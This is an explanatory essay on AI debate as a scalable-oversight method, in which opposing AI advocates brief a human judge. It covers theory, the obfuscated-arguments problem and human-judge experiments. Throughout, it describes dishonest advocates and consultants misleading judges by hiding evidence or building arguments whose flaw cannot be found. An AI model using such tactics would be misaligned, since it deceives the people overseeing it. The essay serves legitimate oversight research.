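# Opposing AI advocates before a human decision-maker: does hearing both sides keep the judgment human?

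## What is an adversarial AI briefing, and what problem is it meant to solve?

An adversarial AI briefing is a document or live exchange in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question before a person, who then decides it. The models are the *advocates* (research papers usually call them debaters) and the person is the *judge*. Some experiments use people as the advocates, and others use a weaker AI model as the judge. The AI version of the idea dates from *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, who wanted a way to supervise machines whose work people cannot evaluate without help.

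### A director with thirty minutes

Suppose a research director at a battery company has thirty minutes to accept or reject a finding from an AI system. The system wrote its own code to analyze the records of 60 test cells, half of which contained a new additive, and concluded that the additive makes a cell last 30 percent longer. If the director accepts the finding, the additive goes into pilot production; otherwise, the project ends. Reproducing the result by cycling a fresh batch of cells would take seven weeks, and even reading the code properly would take several days.

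With one AI adviser, the director gets a two-page memo recommending acceptance. It contains the size of the effect, a plausible chemical mechanism, a chart, and a note on the second page that the analysis covers 49 cells after standard quality exclusions. The director can ask follow-up questions, but won't ask about the exclusions if they don't seem odd, and any answer comes from the same AI that wrote the memo.

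A *static two-sided briefing* gives the director one argument for each side, with no rebuttal. (Some papers call this double consultancy or one-turn debate.) The page in favour looks much like the memo. The page against opens with the exclusions. The system dropped 11 cells as faulty, nine of which contained the additive, and the gain falls to 6 percent when all 60 cells are included. The director now knows about this serious objection but hasn't seen a reply to it, and the nine cells may really have been faulty.

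In a live *debate* the advocates answer each other, and here the director can also ask questions. The advocate in favour replies that the nine cells had leaking seals, and quotes pressure readings. The director asks when the system decided to drop leaking cells. The opposing advocate quotes a project log in which the rule first appears a day after the early lifetime results. The first advocate points to a technician's note about bad seals from the week before. After twenty minutes the director has not reproduced any results, but the dispute has narrowed to whether one dated note covers those nine cells, and a person can read the note. This example is invented, and real exchanges may go less well.

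### When the only account of the work comes from an AI

In every version of the story, the director has the authority to say no. But if everything a person knows about a piece of work comes from the system that did it, their power to correct or stop that work may be only formal. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an actor's oversight of a research process as the extent to which the actor understands the process and exercises informed control over it. A director who signs off on the memo exercises control, but it is hard to call that control informed.

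Chan and colleagues use the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen this gap. Automated researchers can produce more experiments, code and decisions than people have time to review, their results may involve unfamiliar mathematics, and human researchers who stop doing hands-on work may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Automation could also narrow the gap, since AI agents leave extensive logs and AI tools can do some of the checking. An adversarial briefing would be one such tool. But Chan and colleagues caution that better oversight methods won't help an organisation that skips oversight to save money or out of negligence.

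There is decent evidence that AI has begun to produce work faster than people can check it, though most of that evidence concerns software and comes from one company. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. AP (2026) reported its headline finding that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That figure does not measure how well anyone checks the results, and it is hard for outsiders to verify. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, and much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

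Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from mid-2026, reports that human code review "has become a new bottleneck" at the company and that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. It also describes a project in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety for 800 cumulative hours. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the agents designed every experiment. The agents scored far higher on that rubric than two human researchers who had spent about a week on the problem, but the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which a manager would not have known from the score alone.

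Changes entering Anthropic's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, according to *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt, 2026). The Claude Code team, which builds the company's coding tool in a separate repository, has moved most of the reading of code to machines. Between June and September, the share of changes that this team had to revert fell by more than 40 percent, so less human reading did not bring more visible breakage. Code is a favourable case, though, because tests run quickly and a team can often undo a bad change soon after it lands. There is no test suite for a claim about battery life, and pilot production is expensive to undo.

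Research repositories are under pressure too. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month. Hahnel (2026) reports in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* that arXiv called the limit a stopgap while its moderation adapts. Hahnel defends the wider publishing that AI makes possible, but asks who will do the checking.

### The terms that experiments use

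An experimenter testing whether debate helps has to compare it with something, and the choice of comparison matters. The simplest comparison is *direct answering*, in which the judge gets the question and the candidate answers but no help, as if the director had to vote on the additive knowing only its name and the claimed 30 percent. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) do something close to this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They record each judge's *prior belief*, which is what the judge thinks before hearing any argument and how confident they are, and then ask again after the debate. A director who has watched four additives fail and starts out 80 percent sure that this one will too has a strong prior belief.

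*Consultancy* gives the judge a single adviser who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced this condition as a worst case. In *open consultancy*, the adviser argues for whichever answer it chooses, which is closer to the director asking a chatbot whether the additive works.

The same adviser can look very different under these two conditions. Suppose an adviser is right nine times in ten when it can choose which answer to argue for. A director who always agrees with it is then also right nine times in ten, but under consultancy that director is right only half the time. So even if judges do better with debate than with consultancy, they may not do better with debate than with the adviser they already have.

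*Information asymmetry* means that the advocates can read evidence that the judge cannot. Michael and colleagues created it by giving the advocates a full short story and showing the judge only their arguments and the brief passages they quoted, which the interface highlighted as verbatim. The director is in the same position if the advocates can search the whole project log and the director sees only the lines they quote. Carro and colleagues relied instead on a gap in ability, with a strong model arguing before people who were not experts in the subject. Their advocates had no privileged access to the answers.

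*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure people's reliance on AI advice, gives the standard definitions of two mistakes a judge can make. *Overreliance* is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong, as when the director approves a useless additive because of the memo. *Underreliance* is rejecting the AI's answer when it is right, as when the director turns down a good additive out of a general distrust of AI. A briefing that merely makes people more suspicious will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, so a researcher who measures only overreliance can wrongly conclude that the briefing helped people tell good advice from bad.

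*Calibration* is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. If the director claims to be 70 percent sure about each of twenty findings, about fourteen of those verdicts should turn out correct. Michael and colleagues built an incentive for this into their experiment. The judge stated a probability for each answer, and the final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue the session. The best possible score is zero. Take a judge who is in fact right 70 percent of the time. Ignoring the charge for time, stating 70 percent loses about 0.88 points per question on average, and bluffing with 95 percent loses about 1.35, so honesty about one's doubts pays. The second part of the formula puts a price on each further round, which makes it worth continuing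 only while another exchange is likely to teach the judge enough. The director's half hour sets a price as well, if a cruder one.

### Debate for training and debate for deciding

Irving and colleagues described debate as a game for training AI, not chiefly as a way to brief directors. Two agents receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. Training on the verdicts pushes both agents towards whatever wins, which the researchers hope is telling the truth.

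Irving and colleagues point out that after training, the agents can state their answers without debating, although they could simulate a debate internally to strengthen an answer. They also expected human time to be scarce during training, and suggested building another model to predict human verdicts so that people would not have to judge most of the debates.

The director uses debate to make a real decision, reading the argument directly and settling one matter with one verdict. A judge's random slip during training has little effect because there are a great many other verdicts, but the same slip by the director sends a useless additive into production. Both advocates may also be wrong, in which case the director can answer "not yet" and order a smaller test. Experiments with two fixed answers leave out that option. A training team can accept verdicts that are right often enough, whether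 or not the judge understood the subject, but an organisation that has to answer for the decision probably cannot.

Most of the experiments grew out of the training problem. Michael and colleagues built consultancy as a harsh stand-in for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method that trains a model to produce outputs people rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model may learn to give answers that sound right but are false. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a member of the same team gave the example of an AI that writes a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation for people who do not understand the science. The director is in nearly the same position, but the speaker was concerned with giving the AI good feedback so that the report improves. Carro and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still present debate mainly as a way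 to get better training signals from human supervisors.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) observe that much research on supervising strong AI systems uses oversight to produce training signals, whereas at deployment the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. They liken the second situation to consultancy. In both, one adviser answers a weaker judge's questions, but an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to defend the wrong answer half the time. The open version of consultancy is therefore usually the fairer comparison for the director.

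There are two competing views on whether the director should want a second advocate. One is that the format restores independent judgment. An advocate whose task is to find the weak point can give the director a reason to say no that the first adviser had no cause to mention, and a director who still says yes has at least heard the case against. The other is that the director has only gone from depending on an adviser to depending on how the contest is set up. Somebody chose the question, the two positions and the time limit, one company may have trained both advocates, and the director learned what lay behind the 11 missing cells only because an advocate brought it up.

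## Why might two opposed advocates reveal more than one adviser?

In the debate game that Irving and colleagues proposed, one advocate's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to raise whatever the other would rather leave out. In their example, one advocate recommends a vacation in Alaska and the other recommends Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until the first advocate points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, and Bali wins if the first has no answer. A single adviser who favoured Bali would have had no reason to mention passports.

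In a debate over whether to vacation in Alaska or Bali, the judge hears only a small part of what could be said. The advocates follow one line of argument to its end, and an advocate who switches to Hawaii halfway through loses. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching a single game of Go between two strong players. A novice can't evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the result is evidence about which moves were good. One short debate can likewise stand in for all the arguments nobody made, because an advocate with a better argument would have used it. This reasoning fails if the advocates are bad at choosing their best line of argument.

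The argument for opposed advocates depends entirely on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to defend a whole story, which an opponent can refute by finding one flaw. Irving and colleagues say this has to be tested in each setting, and the later experiments with human judges bear on it. In their own first test, the judge was an image classifier that could see only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It got 59.4 percent of digits right on its own and 88.9 percent when two agents competed to convince it.

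### Questions that a single proof cannot settle

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for the second advocate. They replace the human judge with a *polynomial-time* algorithm, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. This is the usual way to model a judge with limited time. The advocates get unlimited computing power.

With a proof from a single prover, a judge can settle questions in the class NP, where every "yes" has a proof that the judge can check quickly. For example, a prover can show that there is a route through forty warehouses shorter than 900 kilometres by giving the route, and the judge can add up the distances. It is harder to prove that White can force checkmate within twenty moves in a chess game. The prover can show a strong first move, but White must win against every possible reply, and there are far too many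 replies to list. An opponent makes the list unnecessary by looking for the one reply that refutes the move.

In symbols, a lone prover can establish statements of the form

∃x H(q, x)

where q is the question, x is the proof and H is the judge's check. Adding one reply from an opponent gives

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

which means that there is some x that the judge will approve whatever y the opponent comes up with. Each further round adds another layer. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, perfect play lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns, and counting exactly how many primes there are below some enormous number. Complexity theorists believe that it is much larger than NP, though nobody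 has proved this.

The theorem assumes perfect advocates and a judge who makes no mistakes, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. A judge can also get beyond NP without a second advocate. The cryptographer Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that one prover is enough for all of PSPACE if the judge can ask randomly chosen follow-up questions and accept a tiny chance of error. Zhang and colleagues build on that tradition with a scheme in which a person hears from one AI and accepts its claim once it has passed enough checks. But each check needs a known chance of exposing a false claim. A conference schedule with a fixed list of requirements offers such checks, since the organiser can pick requirements at random, but a claim about battery life usually doesn't.

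### One false step in a thousand

Suppose an AI presents a calculation with 1,000 steps, each of which computes a new number from the previous one. Step 618 is wrong, and the judge has time to check only one step. Irving and colleagues describe a method for this kind of case that repeatedly halves the stretch in dispute.

The proposing advocate has stated the final number, and the opponent says it is wrong. The proposer must then state the number after step 500. The opponent accepts it, so any error must lie in steps 501 to 1,000. The proposer states the number after step 750 and the opponent rejects it, which leaves steps 501 to 750. The next midpoints are 625 (rejected), 563, 594 and 610 (all accepted), 618 (rejected), and 614, 616 and 617 (all accepted). After these ten exchanges, the advocates agree on the number after step 617 and disagree on the number after step 618. The judge does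 step 618 and sees who is right.

Doubling the length of the calculation adds only one exchange, so a million steps would take about twenty. An opponent who invents an error gains nothing, because the narrowing then ends at a correct step and the judge rules for the proposer. The judge can skip the other 999 steps because the opponent had every reason to challenge them and did not.

Without an opponent, the judge would have to search for the error. Checking one step at random would find it one time in 1,000, and the judge would have to check 950 steps for a 95 percent chance of finding it. The judge could ask the adviser which step looks weakest, but an adviser whose goal is to get the calculation approved has no incentive to name step 618.

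There is an even quicker version, called cross-examination, in which the proposer writes out every intermediate result at once and the opponent names one faulty step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits, or binary digits, the judge has to read. For a computation built from s elementary logical operations, they show that the judge needs at most

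log₂(s) + 3

bits. With about 1,000 operations that comes to 13, of which ten identify the operation and three give its two inputs and its claimed output. They also prove that any problem that debate can efficiently decide needs only on the order of log n bits, where n is the length of the input. A bit is not a unit of human effort, of course, and one step in a chemical argument might take a whole afternoon to check. But the result is a reason to hope that the judge's share of the work will grow slowly as the AI's share gets longer.

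The judge doesn't learn much about the subject this way. After the halving, they know that the calculation fails at step 618, but may have no idea what the rest of it does. The speaker in the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* hopes the human will end up fully understanding why an answer is correct, using the models only as tools for getting there, but the mathematics doesn't guarantee that.

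### When neither advocate can find the flaw

The opponent in this example knew where the error was. But *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, many of them about physics problems, in which a dishonest debater could frequently build an argument with a fatal error that nobody could locate, including the debater who built it. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

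They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. Quick tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest advocate claiming that it is prime can pick a number X and make two statements: RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and it has none above X. The honest advocate knows that at least one of these is false, but reliably saying which would amount to factoring the number. Repeatedly halving the range doesn't help, because the honest advocate has to guess at every step, and almost any small range that the judge ends up checking will contain no factor.

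Barnes and Christiano think a judge could probably see through this particular trick, since factoring is so much harder than testing for primality. They worry more about ordinary arguments. The dishonest debater picks a plausible subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if that answer is wrong. They argue from that subclaim to another, and so on. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

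Honest arguments can be just as unwieldy. When Barnes and Christiano mapped out two honest arguments about physics, each contained around 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. On the most basic claims they had reached, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points, so the judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of something to favour the honest side. A sound argument with a dishonest critic therefore looks much like a broken argument with an honest critic. In both cases the critic says there must be a mistake somewhere but can't point to it. Every step the judge checks in the sound argument is correct, and so is nearly every step in the broken one.

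One response is to have the advocates write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, instead of narrowing it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) takes this approach and proves that the honest side can then win with limited computing power. But as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, reasoning that is short for an AI can become too long for the AI to feasibly produce when every step must be checkable by a human.

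*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol that still narrows the dispute but no longer asks the opponent to find the flaw. An advocate called the prover splits a claim into a few subclaims, and an opponent called the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on the chosen subclaim until they reach something a person can judge. The prover scores only by correctly naming the direction of an error, and scores more when the error is bigger.

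Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. The prover challenges one of these estimates. That subclaim is probably true, in which case the estimate was only ten points too low. After a second split of the same kind, the estimate is off by about one point. An argument whose flaw nobody can find would have won under halving, but here the prover gains almost nothing from it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, on average, an estimator can resist a dishonest prover this way without needing vastly more computing power than the prover has.

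Honest provers pay for this, because an estimator can also sink a correct argument by casting a little doubt on many subclaims at once. To rule that out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most

ρ · ε

so a small ρ means a sturdy argument. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Nine of those 40 could turn out to be wrong and the majority would still favour the drug. In this case ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

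A calculation in which every step must be right is much more fragile. If the 1,000-step example is split in half ten times, ρ is 2 at each split, and the gap in reward between honest and dishonest provers shrinks to about one part in 1,000, which is no better than having the opponent challenge steps at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs for mathematical claims and keep the new protocol for fuzzier evidence. The protocol rejects true arguments that aren't stable, so protecting against obfuscated arguments causes some underreliance.

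The theory is not yet settled. An earlier version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the corrected version of July 2026 describes the protocol as mitigating obfuscation. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so a judge may still be unable to tell who is right about a particular one. Obfuscation is therefore still a serious objection to relying on a live debate for long arguments.

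### Advocates who disclose only what suits them

Economists reached the same question by studying courts and lobbying. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) ask when competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. The parties in their model can hide facts but cannot forge them.

Suppose four facts bear on whether a director should approve the battery additive: the treated cells in the analysis lasted longer, the chemistry is plausible, the system excluded nine treated cells, and the additive makes each cell 4 percent more expensive. An adviser who wants approval writes a memo that mentions only the longer life and the chemistry, and a trusting director approves. A warier director, who knows that cost and exclusions always matter, notices that the memo mentions neither and assumes the worst.

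An opponent who wants the director to say no, and is just as selective, would report the exclusions and the cost. The director would then have all four facts without needing to know what to ask for, even though neither advocate was candid.

Milgrom and Roberts reach much the same conclusion in general terms. A sophisticated and well-informed decision-maker may not need competing advisers. Competition generally isn't enough to make up for a lack of sophistication, but if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, it can reduce how much prior knowledge and suspicion the decision-maker needs. How opposed their interests are depends on the fact in question. If one company built both advocates and its data-logging software corrupted the lifetime records, perhaps neither advocate would have any reason to mention it.

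In this model, the parties already have the information. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, consider who will look for it. As Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain the argument in *Sequential Advocacy*, an employer often cannot write a contract that pays for evidence and can only reward people according to the resulting decision. This makes it hard to get one person to investigate both sides, because an investigator who finds one point for a project and one against it leaves the decision unchanged, as if they had found nothing.

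Suppose an investigator will earn a bonus of 100 if a project goes ahead, and has already found a good argument for it. Looking for objections would take effort worth 10, with a 30 percent chance of finding one that would stop the project. The search would lower the expected bonus from 100 to 70 and require the extra effort, so the investigator doesn't search. A second person, who is paid only if the project is stopped, will do the same search for any bonus above about 33. Beniers and colleagues add that the employer can pay less by having the two work one after the other, because it can set the second reward after seeing what the first search found. However, this makes the decision slower or the search less thorough.

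An AI adviser trained on whether people approve its recommendations may end up with incentives like the first investigator's. An obvious remedy is to have a second model look for objections, which takes far less work than cycling battery cells for seven weeks.

But opposition can also lead both sides to investigate less. *A Demand-Side Driven Explanation of Niche Lobbying* (Lefebvre and Martimort, 2026) models interest groups that choose how hard to investigate. Suppose a decision-maker thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the facts favour a proposal. A group in favour of it has a 60 percent chance of discovering the truth, and reports what it finds only if that helps its case. If no other group is investigating, its silence lowers the decision-maker's estimate to about 29 percent, by Bayes' rule. If an equally diligent opponent also investigates and stays silent, the two silences cancel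 out and the estimate stays at 50 percent. Silence then hurts each group's case less, so both have less reason to investigate.

In this model, groups that specialise in different questions search harder than groups that compete over the same one. Lefebvre and Martimort also cite earlier work by Kartik, Lee and Wu in which adding experts can leave the decision-maker worse off. It is unclear how far this applies to AI advocates, which may have no other tasks competing for their time. Still, these results suggest checking that each advocate searched the files, since having an opponent does not guarantee that it did.

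### What the arguments take for granted

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) lists what a good test of debate would require. A 2025 safety-case sketch from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sets out what would have to be true for training by debate to make an AI system safe. Together with the economic models, these two papers suggest five conditions a briefing must meet for the theory to apply.

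- The advocates' interests must be opposed on the point that matters. Two models with a motive or a blind spot in common may leave out the same fact.
- The advocates must have comparable skill. Irving and Askell hope that misleading the judge will be a losing strategy as long as the two sides are reasonably well matched. If one side is much better at arguing, its victory says less about the answer.
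- Both advocates need access to the same evidence, and should know more than the judge. An opponent who can't search the project log will never find the nine excluded cells.
- The dispute must come down to something that the judge can check. Irving and Askell point out that nobody can usefully debate a coin flip that only the debaters saw. In a software example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues' work on prover-estimator debate, an argument about a large code change narrows to which version of a library is running in production, and a person can look that up.
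- The judge's errors must not systematically favour falsehood. Random slips matter little in training, but UK AISI sees no such escape from systematic errors, such as those that come from bias or emotion.

The condition on the judge's errors may be the hardest to meet. Irving and Askell think of debate as an amplifier that would make good judges better and bad judges worse, with some threshold of ability in between. They don't know which side of the threshold most people are on, and say the threshold itself is only an intuition. Zhang and colleagues note that formal analyses of debate treat the human's judgments as correct by definition, whereas a real person can get even a simple check wrong. UK AISI warns that an advocate could change the meaning of a word partway through an argument. A judge who sees only the final step might miss the change.

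In a static two-sided briefing, well-matched advocates can argue opposite sides from the same files. But without rebuttals, they can't reliably narrow a dispute to a point that can be checked. The page against the additive might happen to include the decisive fact that an opponent would raise in cross-examination, but the dispute over the missing cells narrowed to one dated note only after several replies.

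A static briefing also gives the advocates no chance to notice that the judge has misunderstood something. Irving and Askell ran an informal debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, and the lay judge picked the liar. The judge had misread the question, and the honest expert never realised. In the next debate, Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem.

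The case for a static briefing must rest mainly on disclosure. Two selective advocates can show the director all four facts about the additive without answering each other. But Milgrom and Roberts assumed that the parties could not forge facts, and a language model can, so each page needs to quote records that the director can look up.

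## Do people who cannot see the evidence judge better after a debate?

The best-known experiments with human judges use a reading test called *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021). It consists of multiple-choice questions about texts of roughly 5,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The question writers had read each text in full. Human readers got 93.5 percent right, but readers under tight time limits could answer only half of the questions, so skimming often isn't enough.

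Most of the texts are science-fiction stories, which suit the experiment because the experimenter knows the right answer and a judge who has not read the story can do little more than guess.

### Arguments that made no difference

The first results were negative. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and came with one to three short passages from the story the question was about. The judges were 194 crowd workers, who could open the story for only 90 seconds. They had either the story alone, the story with the selected passages marked, or the marked story and the arguments.

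In about half of the questions, one wrong answer had fooled hurried readers and also struck careful readers as the best decoy. On these, the workers were right 68.0 percent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 percent with the passages, and 71.7 percent with the passages and the arguments, so adding the arguments to the passages did not help. Of 91 workers who answered a survey afterwards, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them as too misleading.

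Parrish and colleagues suspected that the arguments failed because the two writers never answered each other. So Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They also kept only the better half of 32 freelance judges and allowed five minutes for each verdict. Judges with only the story and the passages were right 74.8 percent of the time, and judges who also had the arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2 percent, which is not a significant difference. When the researchers changed the payments so that judges earned the most by abstaining unless they were at least 75 percent sure, the share of wrong answers was almost the same with arguments (13.3 percent) as without (13.7 percent).

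Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and rebuttals, and the averages were all above seven out of ten. But the control group already had the passages that the advocates had picked out, so the comparison tested only what the arguments and rebuttals added to them. The judges could also search the story themselves, and may have paid little attention to what the advocates wrote.

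### Hiding the story

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both advocates and judges. An advocate could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and a consultant arguing alone could write twice as much. The judge could ask questions and chose when to stop.

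Judges were right in 84 percent of human debates and 74 percent of human consultancies. A gap at least this large would occur about one time in 25 if the formats were equally good (p = 0.04). The debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for the consultancies, and revealed only 3.5 percent of the story. Michael and colleagues estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5 percent, because some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer key.

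Consultancy looks worse under their scoring rule, which deducts points for every extra round. A judge who immediately answers "50 percent" and stops scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies, so by this measure the judges in consultancies would have done better not to listen to the consultant.

On its own, the ten-point gap is modest evidence. The team only devised the consultancy condition in June 2023, four months into data collection, when the participants already had plenty of practice with debates. Some participants changed during the study, and six of the 19 participants were members of the research team. The p-value, adjusted for differences between judges, was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

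With OpenAI's GPT-4 as the advocate, the gap disappeared. Judges were right in 78 percent of AI debates and 80 percent of AI consultancies, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted about a third as much of the story per round as the human debaters, and 35 percent of what it quoted in debates was repetition. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87 percent of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one, perhaps because its clumsy lies revealed which side it was on. Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40 percent of the time, which left more for an opposing advocate to correct.

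Michael and colleagues also reviewed every wrong verdict in the human sessions. In 46 percent of the wrongly judged debates, the honest advocate had failed to use important evidence from the story. In 52 percent of the wrongly judged consultancies, the judge had failed to draw the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. They see this as hopeful for debate, because more skilled advocates should miss important evidence less often, while more skilled consultants should be better at hiding it. That is plausible, but there were only about 25 wrong verdicts in each format, and dishonest debaters would become more skilled too.

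Judges made mistakes of their own. In 38 percent of the debates they judged wrongly, they missed a clear argument from the honest side, and in a quarter of those debates they stopped after one round, before either advocate could answer the other.

Debate also improved calibration. The average gap between the judges' final confidence and their accuracy was 11 percentage points in human debates and 17 in human consultancies. But judges who ended a human debate at least 95 percent confident were right only 88 percent of the time.

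### AI advocates that argue well

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear benefit from AI advocates. The researchers made a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, more persuasive without retraining it. At each turn it wrote 16 arguments, and a second model standing in for the judge picked the one most likely to win. Sessions lasted three rounds, with a total of 900 words of argument whether there were two advocates or one.

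Human judges were right 88 percent of the time with debate and 78 percent with consultancy. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 percent of the time, but on a separate set of 24 questions, so debate's 28-point gain over no help is approximate. The main test, with 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 verdicts, is much firmer evidence than the earlier study's ten-point gap. Julian Michael, who had led the study with debate students, told Quanta Magazine that the team "basically got the models to be good enough at debating" for results to appear.

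To test whether the judge needs to take part, Khan and colleagues compared *interactive* debate, in which the judge could comment or ask a question after each round, with *static* debate, in which the judge read a finished transcript. Accuracy was identical. They found this surprising, since questions let a judge steer the advocates towards what is still unclear. The result also fits poorly with the informal debate in which Irving and Askell's lay judge misread the question and picked the liar, though a question about a story's plot is probably harder to misread than one about theoretical computer science.

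A static debate in this sense still contains rebuttals, unlike a static two-sided briefing. The closest evidence on whether rebuttals matter comes from AI judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that AI judges were equally accurate after one-turn and two-turn debates on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds.

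These findings help to explain the earlier null results. Michael and colleagues had listed three differences between their own experiment and those of Parrish and colleagues: their judges could continue the debate for as long as they wanted, could ask questions, and could not read the story. The questions now look unimportant, and so, at least for AI judges, does the number of rounds. The best remaining explanation is that the judges could not read the story. The arguments may add little for people who can read it, even for 90 seconds, but they are all that other judges have to go on.

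Judges were right more often when they were more confident. They were at least 75 percent confident in 65 percent of the static debates, and 94 percent of those verdicts were right. By subtraction, about 77 percent of the other verdicts were right. A director could act on the confident verdicts and order a test for the others. Debate was more accurate than consultancy at every confidence threshold the researchers used. These judges tended to be underconfident in debates, but the interface did not let them report confidence above 95 percent. In Michael and colleagues' study, judges at the top of the confidence scale were overconfident.

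When the researchers combined several people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by confidence, accuracy with debate rose to between 95 and 98 percent.

### Does more persuasive mean more truthful?

The title of the study by Khan and colleagues refers to a result with AI judges. The researchers built 20 advocates of varying skill from four language models and ran a tournament to rate how often each could persuade a GPT-4 Turbo judge. When two copies of the same advocate debated each other, the judge chose the correct answer more often if the advocate was more persuasive. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants led the judge to more wrong answers.

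In debate, extra skill helped the advocate with the right answer more than its opponent, but in consultancy it helped advocates for wrong answers more. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained to be helpful and honest are initially poor at lying, which leaves more room for improvement when they are pushed to persuade.

The check with human judges was small. They were less accurate in debates between two weaker models than in debates between GPT-4 Turbo advocates, which fits the trend. But their accuracy was very similar for the two weaker models, even though AI judges had rated one far more persuasive than the other. People and language models apparently differ in what persuades them, so the curve found with AI judges may have a different shape for human judges.

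Another explanation for the fall in consultancy is that the AI judge in this experiment was far too easy to exploit. According to the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, it believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. The follow-up on self-play trained a better-calibrated judge, and debate was then the only format in which stronger advocates significantly improved the judge's accuracy. So the upward trend in debate has held up better than the downward trend in consultancy, but neither has been tested thoroughly with people.

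The human judges' mistakes followed the same pattern as before. In 67 percent of the debates they judged wrongly, the advocate with the right answer had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained one that would have settled the question. In 74 percent of the consultancies they judged wrongly, the judge could not get the key evidence from the consultant. A judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether the consultant is hiding it or none exists.

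### Two answers and genuine quotations

Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and called unambiguous, and removed by hand any that did not work with two options. The judge therefore knew that exactly one of the two answers was right, so refuting one proved the other. The director can't reason that way, because even if the opposing advocate shows that the additive doesn't make cells last 30 percent longer, the true figure could still be 6 percent, zero, or negative.

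Even in QuALITY, some questions call for interpretation, for example about a story's mood. Parrish and colleagues noticed that on these questions the two sides were more evenly matched and both answers could be partly right. They suspected that such questions made debate especially difficult. Whether a finding is strong enough to justify pilot production is a question of this sort.

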